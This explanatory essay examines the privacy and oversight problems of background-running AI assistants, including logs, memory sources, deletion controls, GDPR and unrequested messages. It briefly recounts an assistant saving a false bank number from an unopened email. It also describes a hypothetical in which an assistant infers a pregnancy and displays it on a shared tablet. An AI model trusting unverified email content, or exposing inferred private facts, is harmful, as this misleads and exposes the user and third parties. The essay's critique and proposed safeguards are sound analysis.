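Suppose the tenant is unusually careful and reads her assistant's log every week. At 48 checks a day, the log gains 336 entries between readings. If she has a 10% chance of spotting the bad entry each time she reads the log, she will need nine or ten weeks on average to find it, which is no quicker than waiting for the council to phone.

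She is more likely to notice an action that affects someone else if the log lists it separately from routine checks. She could easily miss "Submitted a form on the council's website" among hundreds of mailbox checks, but would almost certainly see it in a list of two entries. The software could also notify her whenever the assistant submits something to a website for the first time, so that she would find out the same day without opening the log.

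A log can be useful after something goes wrong, even if nobody read it before. It can show what the assistant sent, to whom, and which later runs relied on the same mistake. In the rent case, the tenant could trace the false number to Monday's email and check what else the assistant had saved from it, but only if the log records changes to memory. An entry for the two o'clock check that said "Read 12 messages, nothing to report" would be accurate but would leave out the note.

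Zhang and colleagues suggest recording where each memory came from, running heartbeats in a separate context, and applying stricter checks before an assistant uses background memories in sensitive tasks. They didn't test any of these measures. A separate context would keep the email out of the evening's conversation, but it wouldn't help if the background run could write to the shared notes directly.

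Recording the source seems the most useful of the three for the tenant, if the assistant shows it with the answer. When she asks where to send the rent, the assistant could add that the number comes from an email she hasn't opened, sent from an address she has never received email from. She would see the warning just before paying, even if she had never looked at a log.

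## The privacy of data read when nobody has asked

An assistant can warn the tenant about the rent email only because it has read a message she never opened. When she asks a question, she knows the assistant will search her messages and has a good idea of what it will read. If she asks when the plumber is coming, for example, it should look in the landlord's emails. In a background run, no question limits the search, and she may never learn which messages the model opened or why.

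Suppose she receives 40 emails a day. The assistant might need to read only three of them to answer the question about the plumber. If it also searches every night for ways to help, it has a reason to read all 40, because any of them might contain a bill to query or a date to move.

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* predicts that companies will be tempted to weaken data controls, because agents become more useful as they reach more data. When OpenAI launched Pulse, it planned to connect more apps to get "a more complete picture of your context". Privacy International also worries that agents will create new datasets about people. For example, the conclusions a model draws from the tenant's emails may not exist anywhere else.

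### One night's reading

Suppose the tenant connected her mailbox and calendar so her assistant could watch for news about the boiler. One night it reads a pharmacy receipt for folic acid, a calendar entry for a hospital appointment, and an email in which her sister mentions leaving her husband. The model infers that the tenant is pregnant and that her sister may need somewhere to stay. It saves a note: "Expecting a baby, sister may move in." In the morning, the kitchen tablet displays suggestions for three larger flats near a nursery, and her flatmate sees them first.

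OpenAI gives a milder example, in which a dot looks for apartments that match the user's "budget and preferences". The tenant never mentioned a pregnancy or asked about moving. She may not be pregnant, since people take folic acid for other reasons, but the suggestion has still started a rumour.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear below a reply. However, the summary may omit details that are "unsuitable for the summary", and the sources may not show every factor that shaped the reply. For example, ChatGPT may have a note about a user's baby even if the summary doesn't mention one.

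The gap matters more now that ChatGPT saves information without being asked. OpenAI calls the system "Dreaming", the name Anthropic also uses for its memory feature. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that it combines information from past conversations and updates the result as the user's life changes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents it as a way to fix outdated or incorrect memories across hundreds of millions of users and several years. This helps someone who has moved house, but a user who never chose to save a fact is less likely to think of looking for it.

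### What remains after deletion

ChatGPT has several controls for removing information, and each covers only part of the trail.

| What the tenant does | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to it less | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | A separate memory saved from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
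| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT loses access to the mailbox | Past conversations that used its content |
| Turns memory off | Personalisation from memory stops | Past chats, which can supply new memories if she turns it on again |

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any other copy in files or connected apps. That works for something the user remembers typing, but the tenant never typed anything about a baby. She would have to work out that the idea came from a receipt and a calendar entry. Otherwise, she might delete the suggestion, the note and the chat but leave the receipt and the calendar entry for the next night's run to read again.

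In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to remove deleted data from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, security and fraud. Another exception covers data that the user allowed OpenAI to train on, if OpenAI has already separated it from the account and removed identifying details. If a user allows training in March and deletes a chat in June, OpenAI may still keep the copy used for training.

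A suggestion is even harder to take back once it has left the app. When a dot texts its user, the message passes through Linq, an outside messaging provider, and then stays on the phone until the user deletes it there.

### The published controls

Pulse had the clearest rules for background reading. OpenAI required users to turn on both saved memories and chat history, since the model had little else to work from. Gmail and Google Calendar were off by default, and to let the model read them overnight, the user had to turn on "Allow proactive activity" in each app's settings. Someone could therefore connect Gmail to ask questions about their email without agreeing to nightly reading.

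OpenAI deleted a Pulse card after a day unless the user saved or replied to it. The company promised not to train its models on content from Gmail and Calendar, but it could train on conversations that started from Pulse if the user had left "Improve the model for everyone" on. Suppose a card had summarised an email from the tenant's doctor and the tenant had asked a follow-up question. The summary would then have been both email content and part of a conversation, and OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page which rule would have applied.

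OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for connected apps in general. At the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. At the next, it reads freely but asks before making changes, and the other two let it make some or all changes without asking. The strictest level is poorly suited to an overnight run, which would have to wait for an answer or skip the mailbox. A user who wants help from a proactive assistant will therefore tend to choose a level that lets it read without asking.

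None of the four permission levels separates reading to answer a question from reading in the background. Unless dots have their own switch for background reading, Pulse gave users finer control. Permissions are also separate from memory, retention and training, so tightening them does not erase anything the model has already read.

Because a dot starts with ChatGPT's memory, it may have a lot of information about the user before she connects any apps. Something the tenant told ChatGPT about her health two years ago could shape what her dot looks for tonight. If she wants the dot to start with less, she has to delete things from the memory first.

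When the training setting is on for a personal account, OpenAI may train on chats and "remembered information", which can include content from Gmail. Email that reaches memory could therefore be used for training, though another rule may exclude it, as Pulse's rule excluded email read directly. Turning the setting off avoids this uncertainty. OpenAI does not train on content from Business and Enterprise workspaces by default.

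Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it said it would keep chats for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days otherwise. It excluded raw content from connected services unless that content was copied into the conversation. When Google introduced Personal Intelligence for Gemini in January 2026, it left the connections to Gmail and Photos off by default. It said it did not train directly on users' Gmail inboxes but did train on some prompts and replies. Newer agents from both companies may follow different rules.

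All three companies apply separate privacy rules to the mailbox and the conversation. This works well enough when a person types a question and the model looks something up. In a background run, however, the model copies mailbox content into the conversation without being asked, by writing a message that repeats what it found. It would be safer for information from an email to keep the email's protection wherever the model copies it.

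### People who never connected anything

The tenant's sister wrote to one person about her marriage. She has no account with the assistant's maker, no settings to change and no way of knowing that a model has read her email and saved a note about it.

As more people connect their mailboxes, it becomes harder to avoid writing to a connected one. If one person in ten has connected a mailbox, and each decides independently, someone who writes to five people has a 41% chance of reaching at least one connected mailbox, and someone who writes to 20 has an 88% chance. In practice, friends and colleagues often use the same products, so the real chance will be lower for some people and higher for others.

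Much useful work involves other people's information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts, which presumably requires knowing when each volunteer is free. OpenAI's Meetings plugin takes notes on what everyone in a meeting says. It deletes the audio once the notes are ready but keeps the notes. If a user connects a phone's address book, OpenAI uploads it, checks which contacts use its services, and tells the user if any of the others sign up later.

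Background reading can reduce the sister's privacy even if she never had much control over her email. Mail services have long scanned messages for spam, but a spam filter doesn't record that she is getting divorced or combine her email with a pharmacy receipt. The tenant could always forward the email or read it aloud, but she knows her sister would want the news kept quiet. A model looking for ways to help may treat the divorce as a fact about housing. An assistant could avoid most of this by saving nothing about other people unless its user asks it to.

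Shared devices such as the kitchen tablet raise a related problem, and OpenAI has added two features that help. Since October, users can stay signed in to two accounts on a phone, each with its own memory, and can lock selected chats behind a four-digit PIN. New messages in a locked chat do not personalise other chats. But ChatGPT keeps what it remembered from the chat before it was locked, so a secret could still shape a suggestion outside that chat.

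A lock also protects only a conversation the user knows is private. The tenant couldn't have locked a chat about her pregnancy, because no such chat existed. Unrequested suggestions would be safer if a shared screen showed only "You have an update" and kept the rest behind a PIN.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most of this processing in the European Economic Area, and the UK has its own version. Four of the GDPR's requirements are awkward to apply to background reading.

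Under purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and must not then use it in ways incompatible with them. "Tell me when the landlord writes" is a specific purpose, while "Look for ways to help" covers almost anything. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned about purposes defined so broadly that they allow open-ended tasks.

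Data minimisation means that a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose, so a vague purpose weakens this rule too. To help with the boiler, the assistant needs only the emails from the landlord and the plumber, but if the purpose is help in general, the company can argue that the assistant needs the whole mailbox. The regulator's report also identified a risk that agents will process more personal information than their task requires. A company could reduce that risk by having users choose subjects, such as bills and travel, and filtering out other emails before the model reads the mailbox. The filter would exclude some useful messages, perhaps including the sister's request for somewhere to stay.

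A company also needs a legal basis for processing personal data. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts, and on "legitimate interests" to suggest topics the user may like. A company relying on legitimate interests does not need consent, but its interest must outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who have a right to object. OpenAI asks for consent to personalise advertising.

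Legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this stricter protection also covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, in which a partner's name could disclose sexual orientation. On that reasoning, a note recording a pregnancy inferred from a receipt is health data. The tenant could give explicit consent for her own information when she connects her mailbox, but not for that of a friend who writes to her about chemotherapy.

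The people who write to the tenant are harder to inform than the tenant herself. When a company gets personal data from someone other than the person it concerns, the GDPR normally requires the company to inform that person within a month. The rule doesn't apply if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company would have a good case for that exception here, because writing to everyone in every connected mailbox would be unreasonable and would reveal to them which assistant the tenant uses.

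The GDPR probably doesn't apply to the tenant herself, because it exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons. It doesn't exempt the companies that provide them with the means to do it, so the tenant's sister could ask OpenAI for any data it holds about her, or object to its use. To answer, the company might have to search the tenant's memory for the sister's name, and its reply could expose the tenant's secrets. Under the GDPR, one person's right to a copy of her data must not harm the rights of others. Although the sister has these rights, she would do better to speak to the tenant directly.

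OpenAI extended dots to the EEA, Switzerland and the UK about two months after the first launch. The GDPR does not normally require approval before a launch, so the delay alone is not evidence of a compliance problem. A company must consult the regulator first only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce.

### Messages that start the conversation

A company can also use what it has learned about someone to get them talking again. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to message people first. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation, and only if the person had sent it at least five messages. If the person ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot had to stop. Meta confirmed the test and said the feature let people continue exploring subjects that interested them.

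These limits would prevent the worst pestering, but if they apply to each chatbot separately, someone who has talked to ten chatbots could get ten messages. The limits also don't require a chatbot to have any news. Unlike a package watch, which has nothing to report until the package arrives, a chatbot can always ask a question, such as whether someone has seen any good films lately.

Dots fall somewhere between the two. A dot texts the user about things it has found, but OpenAI's standard of relevance is loose enough to allow many unimportant texts. However, the texting feature doesn't give the dot access to the user's other text conversations.

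When Pulse launched, Axios pointed out that an assistant that takes the initiative could encourage people to hand over more private data. For example, a dot that catches an overcharge on an internet bill gives its user a reason to connect a bank account, which then gives the dot more to write about. Each step may be worthwhile for the user, but she can still end up sharing far more than she would have agreed to on the first day.

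A company's incentive to send unnecessary messages depends partly on how it earns money. OpenAI shows ads to people on its Free and Go plans in Europe and, with their consent, uses their past chats to choose the ads. Dots for personal use come with the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, so an extra message does not directly bring in advertising revenue, though it may help persuade a subscriber not to cancel.

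Reply rates are a poor measure of whether a message was worth sending, because they include replies asking for the messages to stop. A company could instead ask a sample of users, including those who never replied, whether they were glad to have received the message.

### How much a log should keep

The tenant could check much of this with a detailed log, but the log would also record her private life. An entry such as "2:04 a.m., read calendar, hospital appointment, saved note about pregnancy" is what she needs to find the mistake and also what she least wants her flatmate to see. Someone with two minutes at an unlocked tablet would struggle to learn much from thousands of emails, but could easily read a page of conclusions.

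OpenAI's optional Computer History feature keeps a timeline of activity on a Mac, which can be sensitive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, reports that the feature records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps, and that it stores its memory files unencrypted. Another program or person with access to those files could therefore read them. In August OpenAI did not offer the feature in the EEA or the UK.

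A log of background runs can hold much less. It could give the time, the app and a link to each message the model read, without the text. If the tenant deletes the email, the link stops working. Even the sender's name can be revealing if the sender is a clinic, so the log should be protected by the same lock as her private chats.

Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. Deleting everything after 30 days would limit the harm from a leak, and the tenant could still have traced the false bank details, because she set up the payment 11 days after the email arrived. But it would have erased the record of the form about her neighbour's boiler a month before the council phoned. The system could instead delete records of routine reading after 30 days and keep records of actions and changes to memory for a year. At 48 checks a day, the log would then hold about 1,440 routine entries at any time,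 compared with 17,520 if those were also kept for a year.

If the tenant deletes the saved note about the pregnancy, a log entry that quotes the note would still keep that information for the rest of the year. The app should replace the entry's text with "Memory deleted by user" and the date. This would also remove her evidence of what the assistant had wrongly concluded, so the app should let her export the entry first if she wants to complain.
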